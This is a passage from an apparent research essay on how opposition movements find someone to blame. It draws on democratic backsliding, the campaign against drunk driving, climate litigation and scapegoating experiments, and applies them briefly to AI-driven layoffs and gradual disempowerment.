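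Companies now sometimes name AI as the reason for layoffs, which ought to make misdirected blame less likely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported that US employers cited AI for about 55,000 announced job cuts in 2025, less than 5 percent of the total. In January 2026, the consultancy Oxford Economics doubted that firms were replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. It suspected that some were attributing ordinary layoffs, such as those that follow overhiring, to AI to present them as good news.

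Amazon gave two accounts of the same layoffs within a few days. In October 2025, it told staff that it would cut about 14,000 office jobs and called AI the most transformative technology since the internet. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least for the time being, and had more to do with the company's culture. An employee who lost her job could reasonably have blamed the technology, the management or both.

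The older experiments suggest why a company might prefer to talk about AI. Readers who learned that machines had caused layoffs became more inclined to think the firms were justified, while those who read about mistakes by management seemed unwilling to help the managers. Neither experiment measured damage to a company's reputation, and firms may mention AI mainly to impress investors. But if the explanation is false, the blame is misdirected in the opposite way from the one Wu describes, because workers would accept the layoffs as the result of technology when they could have objected to the company's decision.

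This puts a union in an awkward position. If it shows that the directors hired too many people, it has someone to blame, but it weakens its own warnings about AI. If it accepts the company's explanation, it can campaign against the technology, but many people will think the layoffs were inevitable. It could avoid the dispute over what caused the layoffs by demanding that firms retrain or compensate anyone they lay off, whatever the reason. Judging by Ladreit's figures, such a demand would probably have had broad support in 2022.

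## How much does a visible leader help resistance to democratic backsliding?

Citizens usually know whom to oppose when their government takes over the courts, whereas a laid-off clerk may not. Democratic backsliding tends to center on a president or prime minister. Nord and Lindberg (2025), who work with the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project's ratings of political systems, say its main drivers are elected leaders who deliberately dismantle democratic institutions. If a visible opponent made a great difference, we would expect people to resist backsliding fairly well.

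Resistance to democratic backsliding usually fails, at least at first. Nord and Lindberg count 64 episodes since 1994 in which a democracy became significantly less democratic. Of the 49 whose outcomes they know, 40 ended in democratic breakdown. About half of the democracies that broke down recovered later. Having a visible leader to oppose is not enough, though oppositions might have done even worse without one.

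### What a leader gives an opposition

Suppose a president has filled the courts with allies, cut the budgets of hostile universities and sent tax inspectors to the newspapers. Judges, students and journalists have different complaints, which would take different laws to fix. But they can all blame the same person and march for the same demand, that the president leave office. People can understand that demand without legal training, and they will know if they have won.

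The constitution often sets a date for opponents to organize around as well. According to Nord and Lindberg, when a democracy survives backsliding, voters have typically voted the leader out. Presidential term limits also help. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, describes them as a focal point for opposition, and considers conflicts over presidents' attempts to evade them pivotal in Bolivia, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador and Zambia. But Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Daniel Ortega in Nicaragua set the limits aside, and the limits generally worked only where many people mobilized to defend them. Gradual disempowerment has no such date, because the public doesn't vote every few years on whether firms should go on handing decisions to AI.

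A leader also gives rival parties a reason to work together, though that reason may disappear once the leader loses power. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 with a broad coalition against Mahinda Rajapaksa, who had spent ten years weakening the courts and persecuting journalists. The coalition then split. In 2018 Sirisena dismissed his prime minister and gave the job to Rajapaksa, but later had to reverse the decision. Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency in 2019.

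In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) argue that recoveries from authoritarian rule seldom last. Of the countries that have gone from democracy to authoritarianism and back since 1994, only Mali and Malawi sustained their recovered level of democracy for five years, and both ceased to be democracies in the sixth. They attribute this partly to the officials and laws that a leader leaves behind, and partly to successors who like having the extra powers. The demand that a leader go is simple because it leaves open what should happen to those officials, laws and powers.

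### Equally visible leaders, different outcomes

In *Unity makes strength*, Panzano and Tomini (2026) examined 69 episodes of democratic decline between 2000 and 2023. Democracy survived in 43 of them, a much higher rate than Nord and Lindberg found, mainly because Panzano and Tomini included milder declines and counted democracies still declining in 2023 as survivors. No single kind of resistance was present in every case of survival. The most reliable combination was opposition from judges or civil servants together with peaceful protest, plus either action by political parties or pressure from abroad. It fits twenty of the survivors. Some democracies survived with very little resistance because their leaders lacked the organization to go further or had never meant to.

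Panzano and Tomini did not record whether each decline had a single leader behind it, so they can't say what difference a leader makes. Other researchers leave out the leaderless cases. In *What halts democratic erosion?*, Laebens and Lührmann (2021) studied Benin, Ecuador and South Korea, where elected incumbents damaged democracy for several years without destroying it. They excluded Moldova because an oligarch, rather than the incumbent, had driven the decline. In their three countries, resistance worked when a standing constraint, such as a term limit or an independent court, coincided with an economic downturn or public outrage about corruption. The president had been visible throughout, so visibility can't explain why the resistance succeeded when it did.

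Kaufman's figures allow a rough comparison of 22 countries that backslid with 13 where a leader with doubtful commitment to the constitution took office but could not subvert it, including Colombia under Álvaro Uribe and the Czech Republic under Andrej Babiš. The governing party won an absolute majority in the legislature in 20 of the 22 countries that backslid, but in only three of the other 13. Judges also kept more of their independence in the second group. The leader was visible in both groups, so a legislative majority seems to have mattered far more than visibility.

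Colombia and Venezuela are the closest comparison. Uribe and Chávez were both charismatic populists who, as a Global Americans book review notes, were combative toward the press, attacked opponents as enemies of the people and sought reelection by changing the constitution. *Opposition at the Margins* (Gamboa 2017) compares how their opponents behaved. Chávez's opponents tried to remove him, first through an attempted coup in 2002 and then by boycotting the 2005 legislative election, a boycott that gave his side every seat. Uribe's opponents concentrated on protecting institutions and buying time. When he sought a third term, the Constitutional Court ruled against him.

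A visible leader may be a useful target for an opposition, but may also tempt it to try to remove them by irregular means. Nord and Lindberg likewise report that such attempts are the most likely to end in breakdown. Colombia's opposition had an easier task in one respect, since Uribe's side never held more than about 41 percent of the seats. But Chávez also began with only about a third of the legislature, and his opponents' boycott helped him gain the rest.

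Patient, moderate tactics can also fail. Gamboa acknowledges in *How Oppositions Fight Back* that they had little chance in El Salvador, because President Nayib Bukele concentrated power so quickly and met so little objection at home or abroad. Venezuela's opposition eventually had all the benefits a leader can provide. By the unofficial count, it soundly beat Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, in the 2024 presidential election, but he rejected the result.

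### South Korea

South Korea had two confrontations with a president within a decade. Laebens and Lührmann date the decline of its democracy to 2008 to 2016, under two successive conservative presidents. The second, Park Geun-hye, misused the intelligence agencies and manipulated the media, and her officials intimidated journalists. Her fall began only after a corruption scandal in late 2016, when her approval rating dropped to 5 percent. Peaceful mass protests pushed the opposition to start impeachment proceedings, some members of her own party voted for impeachment, and the Constitutional Court confirmed her removal.

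President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024. Crowds gathered at the National Assembly, and lawmakers who got past the soldiers voted within hours to end martial law. Yoon then faced a demand for his removal, tied to scheduled votes. A first impeachment vote failed on December 7 because nearly all of his party's members stayed away. A week later, while huge crowds waited outside, the Assembly impeached him with support from some members of his party. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. Panzano and Tomini see this as a repeat of the pattern that brought down Park.

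Yoon gave his opponents a target and a reason to unite, but Park had done the same for years before her opponents could use it. It probably mattered more that Yoon did something sudden that no one could mistake for ordinary politics. People can get used to a slow loss, whoever is responsible for it. Suddenness could therefore explain much of the effect that a visible leader seems to have on resistance. Hungary is the best place to compare the two explanations, because it had the same leader for sixteen years.

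### Poland

Jarosław Kaczyński, chairman of the Law and Justice party, was Poland's most powerful politician while the party governed from 2015 to 2023, and most Poles regarded him as the person in charge. The prime ministers were Beata Szydło and then Mateusz Morawiecki, and the president was the party's ally Andrzej Duda. Because Kaczyński held neither office, voters could not vote him out of one and could only try to deprive his party of its majority.

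Poland's government packed the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that reviews laws, by refusing to recognize judges the previous parliament had chosen. In January 2016 it gave the treasury minister the power to hire and fire the heads of public television and radio. Judges resisted, with support from the European Commission and the European Court of Justice. Protests over abortion rights drew in people who had paid less attention to the courts. *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries* (Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) argues that such protests showed opposition parties how widespread the discontent was and encouraged them to build a broad alliance. Like the Russians in Latvia whom Commercio studied, many of these protesters came out against a particular new injury, even though the government responsible had been in power for some time.

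In October 2023 Poland's Law and Justice won more votes than any other party, but the opposition parties together won a majority and made Donald Tusk prime minister. They benefited from their opponent's weak position as well as their own efforts. Law and Justice had never held more than 51 percent of the seats in the lower house, while Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, won 68 percent in 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution alone. The courts were not the main difference between the two countries, since judicial independence fell sharply in both. On V-Dem's measure, where 3 to 4 means a highly independent judiciary, Poland fell from 3.65 to 0.99 and Hungary from 3.10 to 0.87.

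Tusk's victory didn't undo the damage. President Duda vetoed his reforms, and the Constitutional Tribunal obstructed his attempt to free the public media from party control.

### Hungary

Hungary's opposition had a clear target in Viktor Orbán, who became prime minister for the second time in 2010 and won three more elections. Riedl and colleagues list Hungary among the countries where protests were sometimes large and quite visible but less effective. The opposition won Budapest in the 2019 local elections. In 2022 six parties, ranging from the left to the formerly far-right Jobbik, ran a joint list behind one candidate for prime minister, Péter Márki-Zay, but Orbán's Fidesz won 54 percent of the vote.

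Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, won 37 percent of the vote in 2026. A new party, Tisza, took 55 percent and 141 of the 199 seats in the April 12 election, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a report by the campaign group D-Hub. Turnout was about 79 percent, roughly nine points higher than in 2022. The previous record was 70.5 percent in 2002, according to MercoPress' *Hungría* (2026).

Orbán was no more visible in 2026 than in 2022, so something else must explain the difference. One possible explanation is the challenger, Péter Magyar, a lawyer from Fidesz's circle who broke with the party in 2024 after a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case. Riedl and colleagues suggest that leaders like Orbán justify their actions by pointing to the sins of earlier governments, so an opposition may need new people before voters will listen to it. Márki-Zay's 2022 coalition included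 the Socialists, who had governed before Orbán, whereas Magyar could attack the government without defending its predecessors.

D-Hub credits Magyar's campaign on the ground. He visited more than 700 towns and villages, and supporters formed over 2,500 local groups. He talked mainly about bread-and-butter issues and welcomed disappointed Fidesz voters, who could join him without admitting that the old opposition had been right. D-Hub exists to promote tactics of this kind, and its account can't separate their effects from those of the economy or of voters' fatigue with one government. Still, it seems likely that Magyar persuaded people to connect troubles they already had with Orbán, a leader they already knew, by telling a better version of what Stone calls a causal story.

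Riedl and colleagues, writing before the election, thought that the chances of resisting start to shrink after roughly a decade. Hungarians resisted successfully after sixteen years, which also counts against the idea that habituation always prevents resistance. Xinhua reported that Tisza campaigned on corruption and the rule of law, so at least some voters had not accepted the changes as normal.

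### Supporters can see the leader too

A visible leader also gives the other side someone to defend. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic measures, such as ignoring court rulings or closing polling stations where the other party was strong. Only a small fraction of participants put democratic principles ahead of their party or preferred policies, and strong partisans were especially unlikely to. Most of the other participants would presumably have condemned the same measures in an opponent.

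Some partisans may not feel that they are forgiving anything. In experiments in the United States and across 22 democracies, reported in *Rationalizing Democracy*, Suthan Krishnarajan (2023) found that people tend to see undemocratic behavior as democratic when it serves policies they like, and democratic behavior as undemocratic when they dislike the policy. Such people know who acted but don't think he did anything wrong, so the trouble starts before blame, at the stage that Felstiner and colleagues call naming.

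These experiments use imaginary candidates, and a real campaign can try harder to change voters' loyalties. But the 2024 American presidential election gives little reason to think that it would succeed. Kamala Harris tried to win over moderate Republicans by presenting herself as the defender of democracy against Donald Trump, but Kaufman reports that Republicans made up almost exactly the same share of her voters as of Joe Biden's in 2020. He adds that incumbent parties did badly that year whatever their message, so her defeat is a poor test of the strategy as a whole.

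Supporters may also stay loyal after a defeat. In January 2023 some of Jair Bolsonaro's followers attacked government buildings in Brazil over an election he had falsely called rigged, and many Brazilians still believe him. In June 2026, two months after Hungary's election, Fidesz chose Orbán as its leader again, although former loyalists had pressed him to leave politics, according to Jutarnji list's *Orban se nakon sloma vratio u velikom stilu* (2026). But partisans don't always forgive. Fidesz's share of the vote fell by 17 points in the Hungarian election, and in South Korea some of Yoon's own party voted to impeach him.

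If an antagonist keeps some people from joining an opposition in this way, a movement against a harm without one has an advantage. An American who objects to closed polling stations may have to vote against her own party to do anything about them. Someone who objects to the spread of AI faces no such conflict as long as no party champions it.

### Known leaders, unclear offenses

Opponents need to identify what a leader did, which is harder than identifying the leader. Riedl and colleagues distinguish several routes by which leaders concentrate power. The most common among their 15 countries is legislative capture, in which a disciplined parliamentary majority passes the necessary laws, as in Turkey, India, Hungary and Poland. Hundreds of elected legislators share responsibility for such laws, whereas a president who shuts down parliament, as Kais Saied did in Tunisia in 2021, plainly acts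 alone.

Governments can make such laws harder to object to by combining popular changes and harmful ones in a single long bill. They can also use rules that someone else wrote. Narendra Modi's party in India has regularly used a 1985 law against legislators who switch parties, and Erdoğan's government used legal tools against its critics that earlier Turkish governments had used against Islamists, Kurds and the far left. Opponents who call this an abuse have to explain why it wasn't one before. The government also says the real threat comes from others, such as immigrants or communists, and its critics must first win that argument.

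Riedl and colleagues think that this uncertainty slows the formation of opposition coalitions. Kaufman describes a similar bind for parties facing a leader who hasn't yet won power. While he is weak, they have many ways to block him but little reason to think he is dangerous. By the time the danger is obvious, they have fewer. So people can know exactly who governs them and still have only a vague idea of what he has done. Javeline's Russian workers, by contrast, knew exactly what they had lost, but most could not settle on a culprit.

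### Erosion without a single leader

In some countries, democracy has declined without any one leader directing it, a pattern Riedl and colleagues call elite collusion. Politicians from several parties share out offices and protect one another from prosecution, and a president who loses an election may join the next president's coalition. Voters can remove the government without changing who holds power, so "leave office" is a much less useful demand.

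By 2023 a loose, leaderless alliance of this kind dominated Guatemala, largely to protect its members from corruption charges. It had barred the main opposition parties from the presidential race, and its members were so confident that they ran against one another. A little-known anti-corruption candidate, Bernardo Arévalo, stayed on the ballot and won. When the alliance tried to overturn the result, someone had to carry out its plans, and its opponents could then name a person, the attorney general, Consuelo Porras. Protesters blocked roads for weeks and demanded that she resign. She stayed, but Arévalo took office, which Riedl and colleagues credit to the protests and strong international pressure.

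Indonesians had a similar opportunity in 2024. President Joko Widodo governed with a very large coalition whose members kept him from staying beyond two terms. When his allies in parliament tried to get around a court ruling that blocked his son from running for office, protests broke out and parliament gave way. In Moldova in the 2010s, the businessman Vladimir Plahotniuc held most of the power, though he never became president or prime minister. Protesters against corruption still targeted him, and the country partly recovered.

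Elite collusion led to worse outcomes in Benin and Nicaragua. In Benin, President Patrice Talon won over so many other politicians after 2016 that no real opposition party could stand in the elections of 2019 and 2021, though the opposition returned to parliament in 2023. Ortega won Nicaragua's presidency in 2006 with 38 percent of the vote because a pact had split his opponents. By 2018 he controlled the courts, the legislature and the police. Nicaraguans then had an obvious antagonist and protested against him in great numbers, but his security forces crushed the protests.

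Resistance in these five countries doesn't look clearly weaker than in countries where a single leader was to blame. But Riedl and colleagues chose their countries to illustrate different routes, so the results can't give a success rate. The dispersed elites also made mistakes and restrained one another, which may have helped the opposition more than the lack of a single leader to blame hurt it. Even a leaderless alliance of politicians is a fairly small group that has to win national elections, so its opponents could still vote against it and, sooner or later, had a particular person to blame.

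## Can a movement succeed without a villain, and what does naming one cost?

In most cases of democratic backsliding, the opposition eventually finds a person to blame. Other movements have grown large while hardly anyone spoke against them. In *Consensus Movements* (1989), the sociologist John Lofland studied American towns that paired themselves with Soviet towns in the 1980s, hoping that friendship between citizens would ease the Cold War. He called this "derailed dissent" in his subtitle because people who might have challenged their government's policies were putting their energy into something few people objected to.

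John McCarthy and Mark Wolfson (1992) define a consensus movement as one whose goals have wide support in a community and meet little or no organized opposition. A conflict movement, such as a union's campaign for higher wages, faces organized opponents. The definition depends on who opposes the goal, not on who causes the harm, so a consensus movement can have a villain as long as nobody organizes to defend him.

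### The campaign against drunk driving

McCarthy and Wolfson's main example is the American campaign against drunk driving. In 1980 a driver killed a thirteen-year-old girl who was walking beside a road in California. He already had a drunk-driving conviction and was out on bail for another hit-and-run from a few days earlier. A patrol officer told the girl's mother, Candy Lightner, that the driver would probably never go to jail for the killing. She quit her job in real estate and founded Mothers Against Drunk Drivers (MADD).

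By 1985 MADD had 377 chapters, with at least one in every state except Montana, according to the National Academies' *Getting to Zero Alcohol-Impaired Driving Fatalities* (2018). States passed 729 laws on drinking and driving between 1981 and 1986. In 1984 Congress pushed states to raise the drinking age to 21 by threatening to withhold highway money. The historian Barron Lerner, in *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving*, puts annual deaths from drunk driving at 25,000 before the campaign and 17,000 by 1985. MADD doesn't deserve all the credit for the drop, since cars and roads were getting safer and a national advertising campaign was telling people not to let their friends drive drunk.

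When Lightner asked California for a task force on drunk driving, politicians lost nothing by agreeing, because the issue seemed unimportant and nobody was likely to object. The Communication Initiative's *Social Construction of an Alcohol Problem*, which summarizes a 1988 article by the sociologist Craig Reinarman, adds that no group could legitimately oppose a bereaved mother's message. The federal highway safety agency was MADD's largest early funder. Wolfson later studied why some states raised the drinking age and found that the size and revenue of MADD's state organizations mattered less than their lobbying and the number of victims among their leaders and members. A movement that nobody opposes may depend more on sympathetic victims than on size.

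Critics of consensus movements argue that people have little reason to give their time to a cause everyone supports, and that an organization relying on goodwill from officials and companies can't risk angering them. Schwartz and Paul, in *Resource mobilization versus the mobilization of people* (1992), conclude that such movements "cannot be instruments of social change".

MADD's treatment of the alcohol industry supports the critics. In its early years, MADD did not campaign against alcohol advertising, and the industry gave it about $50,000. Remove Intoxicated Drivers, a rival group founded two years earlier, did call for limits on advertising, and television news treated the two groups differently. MADD's message also suited broadcasters, who could cover tearful press conferences without risking their income from beer commercials. In the late 1990s MADD added preventing underage drinking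 to its official mission, and it has since worked for higher alcohol taxes and tighter voluntary limits on advertising. The National Academies report that this broader program has been less successful.

However, 729 laws are a good deal of social change. Lerner also recounts that the alcohol industry fought hard against the higher drinking age and a lower legal limit for alcohol in drivers' blood, and lost on both. Schwartz and Paul could reply that MADD had become a conflict movement by then. That would make their claim hard to refute, because any consensus movement that achieved something difficult would no longer count as one. A more modest claim seems right, that a consensus lasts only while the movement demands little of powerful people, but the movement can use the sympathy it has gathered by then to win a few demands that burden them more.

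Conflict with the industry doesn't rule out success either. *Community Mobilization and the Framing of Alcohol-Related Problems* describes activists in seven American cities who campaigned against liquor stores and alcohol billboards. All of them achieved at least some of their goals, and they helped create or change at least six state laws. In Los Angeles, 270 alcohol outlets gave up their licenses after the 1992 riots, and local activists kept many of them from reopening. But the researchers chose cities with at least five years of activism, so campaigns that collapsed early would not appear in the study.

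### The drunk driver as a villain

From the start, the campaign against drunk driving treated the drunk driver as a villain, but it had to persuade the public to see him that way. Until about 1980 many Americans identified with him. Low (2004), in a dissertation on news coverage of Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), describes the attitude as "There but for the grace of God go I". Judges saw an ordinary citizen who had drunk too much once. Legislators hesitated to pass stricter laws, partly because they or their voters might be arrested. Police and prosecutors said that victims had been "in the wrong place at the wrong time".

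People had told what Stone calls an accidental story about drunk driving, and MADD replaced it with one about a person who chose to drink and drive and didn't care what happened. The group called drunk drivers "violent killers". Ross, in *The rise and fall of drunk driving as a social problem*, treats the early 1980s as a change in how people interpreted drunk driving rather than a change in the facts. Some of the old sympathy for drunk drivers remained. In 1994 a Nashville jury tried a man who had run a red light while drunk and killed three people. One juror, who favored a lesser conviction than murder, said he had driven drunk himself the previous weekend.

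Drunk driving was close to being a diffuse harm. Millions of people did it, usually without consequences, and few people thought of bars, suburbs and advertising as causes, though it depended on them. MADD made it someone's fault by drawing attention to the worst offenders, who were easier to blame, like the driver hiding cocaine in Alicke's study. The driver who killed Lightner's daughter was much easier to condemn than a juror driving home from a party. MADD later changed the last word of its name from "Drivers" to "Driving", a milder form that condemns the act instead of the person.

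Few people would publicly defend a man who had killed a child while drunk, so MADD could also condemn him and still have a consensus. He was useful as a villain only as long as MADD left out other possible culprits. Reinarman argued that MADD succeeded when it did largely because its focus on individual wrongdoing suited the Reagan administration and the alcohol industry. Other research cited by the National Academies had warned that drunk driving might be a normal result of a society that drinks for recreation and offers no transport except private cars, which heavier sentences for drivers do not change. About 10,500 people died in alcohol-related crashes in 2017, but according to *Clinical Action against Drunk Driving*, American politicians who want to be reelected seldom promise to do anything about the problem.

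So the campaign is weak evidence that a movement can do without a villain, and better evidence that it can thrive by choosing one whom no one powerful cares to protect. AI companies could probably tolerate a similar campaign against reckless users of AI.

### Responsibility without blame

Some philosophers think that movements against structural harms should not look for a villain. The best-known argument is Iris Marion Young's in *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death. She describes Sandy, a single mother of two who has to leave her apartment because a developer has bought the building. Sandy looks for a home near her job but finds that she needs a car, and she buys one with the savings she needs for a deposit, which leaves her facing homelessness. The landlords, the developer and her employer have all acted lawfully and, for the most part, decently. Young calls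 this structural injustice, meaning that ordinary people pursuing ordinary aims within accepted rules have together put some people at serious risk of deprivation.

Young contrasts two ways of thinking about responsibility for such a harm. In the liability model, which courts use, we look back for whoever caused the harm knowingly and voluntarily, and by blaming them we usually clear everyone else. In her own social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together, because none of them can change the structure alone.

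Young says people's responsibilities differ according to their power over the structure, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act with others. For example, a clothing company that buys from sweatshops has the power to change its contracts, and a student who buys its shirts may belong to a university that can refuse to license them. The sweatshop workers also share responsibility, because they have the strongest interest in change and know most about what is wrong. Young still assigns blame for particular wrongs, so a factory owner who locks the fire exits is guilty.

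She also objects to blame on practical grounds. People who are told that a social problem is their fault tend to become defensive, point to someone more at fault, or dwell on their own guilt instead of the problem. That is a serious difficulty for a campaign that needs to recruit the people it accuses. A campaign against a harm like gradual disempowerment may have to recruit a great many of them, because workers and voters use the technology that displaces them.

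Young's critics say that her model lets people off too easily. In her foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum argues that someone who has a forward-looking responsibility to help reform the housing market and does nothing for ten years must by then be guilty of neglecting it. Otherwise they could go on neglecting it forever, because at each moment their responsibility would concern only the future. Maeve McKeown, in *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024), objects that nobody has the power to change some unjust structures, but powerful companies or governments could change others and choose not to, or keep them going because they gain from them. McKeown thinks that we should blame those companies and governments. Without that blame, Young's model would let a corporation describe its own policy as a burden that everybody shares.

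A few experiments bear on Young's practical claim. In one, reported in *Framing Responsibility in Climate Change Discourse*, S. Mo Jang (2013) had Americans read about excessive energy use by either Americans or Chinese people. Those who read about Americans were more likely to attribute climate change to natural causes. This is close to the defensiveness Young predicted, and it extended to what people believed about the science.

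In *Collective Responsibility Amplifies Mitigation Behaviors* (2016), Nick Obradovich and Scott Guenther drew some participants' attention to how people collectively cause climate change and others' to how they personally contribute to it. In three experiments, thinking about collective causes increased donations to climate organizations by about 7 percent among members of an environmental group and about 50 percent among the general public, while thinking about personal causes made no significant difference. So people can respond to a harm without a villain, at least when nobody singles them out for it. But donating during an experiment is much less demanding than taking part in a campaign, and none of the experiments included a version that blamed a company.

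### How climate change acquired a culprit

For a long time climate change was the standard example of a harm that everyone causes. People burn fuel to get to work and heat their homes, and no single journey makes a noticeable difference. In the mid-2000s the oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal "carbon footprint" and offered the public a calculator for it. *Rhetoric and Frame Analysis of ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) found that ExxonMobil's public statements likewise tended to present climate change as a result of consumers' demand for energy. The footprint is accurate as far as it goes, but it suited an industry that preferred to present its customers as responsible, much as alcohol producers prefer to talk about people who don't drink "responsibly".

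In *Tracing Anthropogenic Carbon Dioxide and Methane Emissions to Fossil Fuel and Cement Producers*, Richard Heede (2014) assigned emissions to the companies and states that extracted the fuel or made the cement, instead of the people who used it. He found that 90 producers accounted for 63 percent of industrial emissions between 1751 and 2010. Most of the gas still came out of customers' cars, furnaces and power stations, so tracing it to producers doesn't settle who is to blame. For organizers, however, a list of 90 producers was much more useful than one of several billion consumers.

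Once a short list had made blame possible, internal documents made it convincing. In 2015 journalists at InsideClimate News and the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Exxon's scientists had studied the greenhouse effect seriously since the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) then found that about 80 percent of the company's internal documents that took a position acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Of its paid newspaper columns, 12 percent did so and 81 percent expressed doubt. ExxonMobil disputes the analysis. The documents turned a story of inadvertent harm into something close to one of intentional harm, since a company that understood the danger and publicly cast doubt on it can't claim ignorance.

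Activists had begun looking for an opponent before the documents came out. In 2012 the writer Bill McKibben argued in *Rolling Stone* that appeals to individuals had failed, partly because people were reluctant to campaign against themselves, and that "movements require enemies". He proposed the fossil fuel industry. Students then asked their universities to sell their shares in it, as an earlier generation had done over South African apartheid. By 2023 about 1,600 institutions with some $40 trillion in assets had made some kind of divestment commitment. The $40 trillion includes everything the institutions own, and only a small part of it was ever invested in fossil fuels.

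Selling an oil company's shares doesn't take money from the company, because somebody else buys them. In *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign*, Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury (2013) expected divestment's direct financial effect to be small and thought that the stigma might matter more, for example by making politicians readier to pass restrictive laws. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman (2019) analyzed American news coverage and concluded that McKibben's divestment campaign had helped move ideas such as a carbon tax from the fringe of the debate toward its center. On that evidence, naming an enemy changed which remedies seemed moderate, but it didn't produce a carbon tax.

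### Taking the culprit to court

Lawsuits require a more exact account of who did what. In 2008 the Alaskan village of Kivalina, which was losing its land to the sea, sued ExxonMobil and other energy companies for the cost of moving. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, partly because the village couldn't trace its erosion to these particular companies when so many others had also emitted, a legal version of Thompson's problem of many hands.

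One way lawyers have tried to get around the lack of a single culprit is to sue over deception. Since 2017, many American states, cities and counties have accused oil companies of misleading the public about the dangers of their products, which shifts attention from diffuse emissions to what particular companies said. By mid-2025, no American court had ordered an oil company to pay damages for climate change, because the parties had spent years disputing which courts should hear the cases.

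The other way is to divide up the harm. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, lives below a glacial lake that might flood his home. He sued the German energy company RWE for 0.47 percent of the cost of flood protection, which was its estimated share of industrial emissions. In May 2025 a court in Hamm rejected his claim because it judged the risk to his house too small, but held that large emitters could in principle be liable for such costs. That spring, in *Carbon Majors and the Scientific Case for Climate Liability*, Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin simulated the climate with and without particular companies' emissions. They estimated that extreme heat caused by Chevron's emissions cost the world economy between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion from 1991 to 2020. Such estimates are uncertain, but the method can measure a company's contribution even if that contribution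 isn't decisive.

Courts can't always give campaigners what they want, even when they accept the argument. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those of its customers, by 45 percent by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It accepted that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions but found no agreed standard for setting one company's percentage. It also doubted the order would help, since other companies could sell the fuel that Shell stopped selling.

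### Do stories about villains move people?

The climate movement's history suggests that naming companies helped it, but many other things changed over the same years. Experiments, which can isolate the effect, suggest a smaller benefit.

In *Virality*, Kai Gehring and Matteo Grigoletto (2025) compared American Twitter posts about climate policy from 2010 to 2021 that cast someone or something as a hero, villain or victim with neutral posts on the same subject. Posts with characters spread further, and villains increased the spread most. In online experiments, people shown such stories remembered the characters better and changed their opinions of them, but did not remember the facts better. A single exposure did not change their support for particular policies.

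This matches the health care experiment by Murad and colleagues and much of the research on policy narratives, the stories that advocates tell about public problems. Crow and Jones (2018) review that research in *Narratives as tools for influencing policy change* and find that villains have had inconsistent effects. In some studies villains divided audiences, and in a study of hydraulic fracturing they affected opinions only indirectly. Heroes did better, as people agreed more with a story the more they liked its hero. Advocates also seemed to do well when they emphasized the hero's actions and said little about the opposition. Crow and Jones still consider villains important because they establish who is to blame.

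One possible reason a villain attracts attention without changing minds about policy is that many of the policies in these experiments don't follow from the villain's guilt. A reader who learns that an oil company lied may want it punished but still oppose a gasoline tax, which he would pay himself. In a story with a hero, the remedy is usually what the hero is doing, so liking the hero and liking the policy are nearly the same thing.

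Anger doesn't always need a villain, either. In *The Strength and Content of Climate Anger* (2023), Thea Gregersen and colleagues asked about 2,000 Norwegians whether climate change made them angry and why. Angrier people were more likely to take part in climate activism or intend to. Many attributed their anger to human behavior in general, such as people not caring. Gamson would expect this kind of anger to turn into resignation. The survey can't show whether the anger or the activism came first, but it suggests that a fairly vague target is enough for some people.

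The most persuasive evidence for naming a villain comes from "truth", a years-long advertising campaign that a foundation began in 2000 to tell American teenagers how tobacco companies had deceived people. In one advertisement, young people piled body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent the smokers who die each day. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared parts of the country where teenagers had seen more or fewer of the advertisements. Smoking among students fell from about 25 percent to 18 percent between 1999 and 2002, and they attributed 22 percent of that decline to the campaign, though the areas may have differed in ways they couldn't measure. The campaign also asked for something easier than protest, because a teenager who was angry at a tobacco company could defy it immediately, and save money, by not smoking.

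### Scapegoats

The villain in the tobacco case had done what the advertisements said, but people also blame convenient targets that have done much less. In *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating* (2012), Zachary Rothschild, Mark Landau and colleagues define scapegoating as placing inordinate blame for a bad outcome on a person or group. They propose that people do this to relieve guilt about their own part in the harm, or to regain a sense of control, because a harm with an identifiable cause is less frightening than one that nobody can explain.

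In experiments on scapegoating, some participants read that people like themselves were to blame for environmental damage, and others read that its causes were unknown. Both groups blamed a corporation more than participants who had read neither account. Guilt explained the increase in the first group, and a feeling of lacking control explained it in the second. Having a plausible scapegoat reduced guilt among people who had felt responsible and made people who had felt helpless feel more in control.

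These two motives match two of the ways a harm can lack an antagonist. A worker who uses an AI assistant and fears its effects on her trade has a reason to feel guilty, while a worker who can't understand why jobs are disappearing has a reason to feel helpless. The experiments suggest that people in both positions will look for someone to blame, even when the harm is diffuse. This is useful to organizers, but it also means that people's eagerness to accept a culprit is no evidence that the culprit is the right one.

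Guilt may also be useful to organizers. In a later paper, *A Cleansing Fire* (2017), Rothschild and Lucas Keefer found that people made to feel guilty about a harm such as sweatshop labor expressed more outrage at a third party who was also involved, and that expressing it made them feel better about their own morality. So some of the anger at a villain may serve to ease people's consciences. A shopper who feels innocent after denouncing a clothing company has less reason to change what she buys or to spend a Saturday campaigning.

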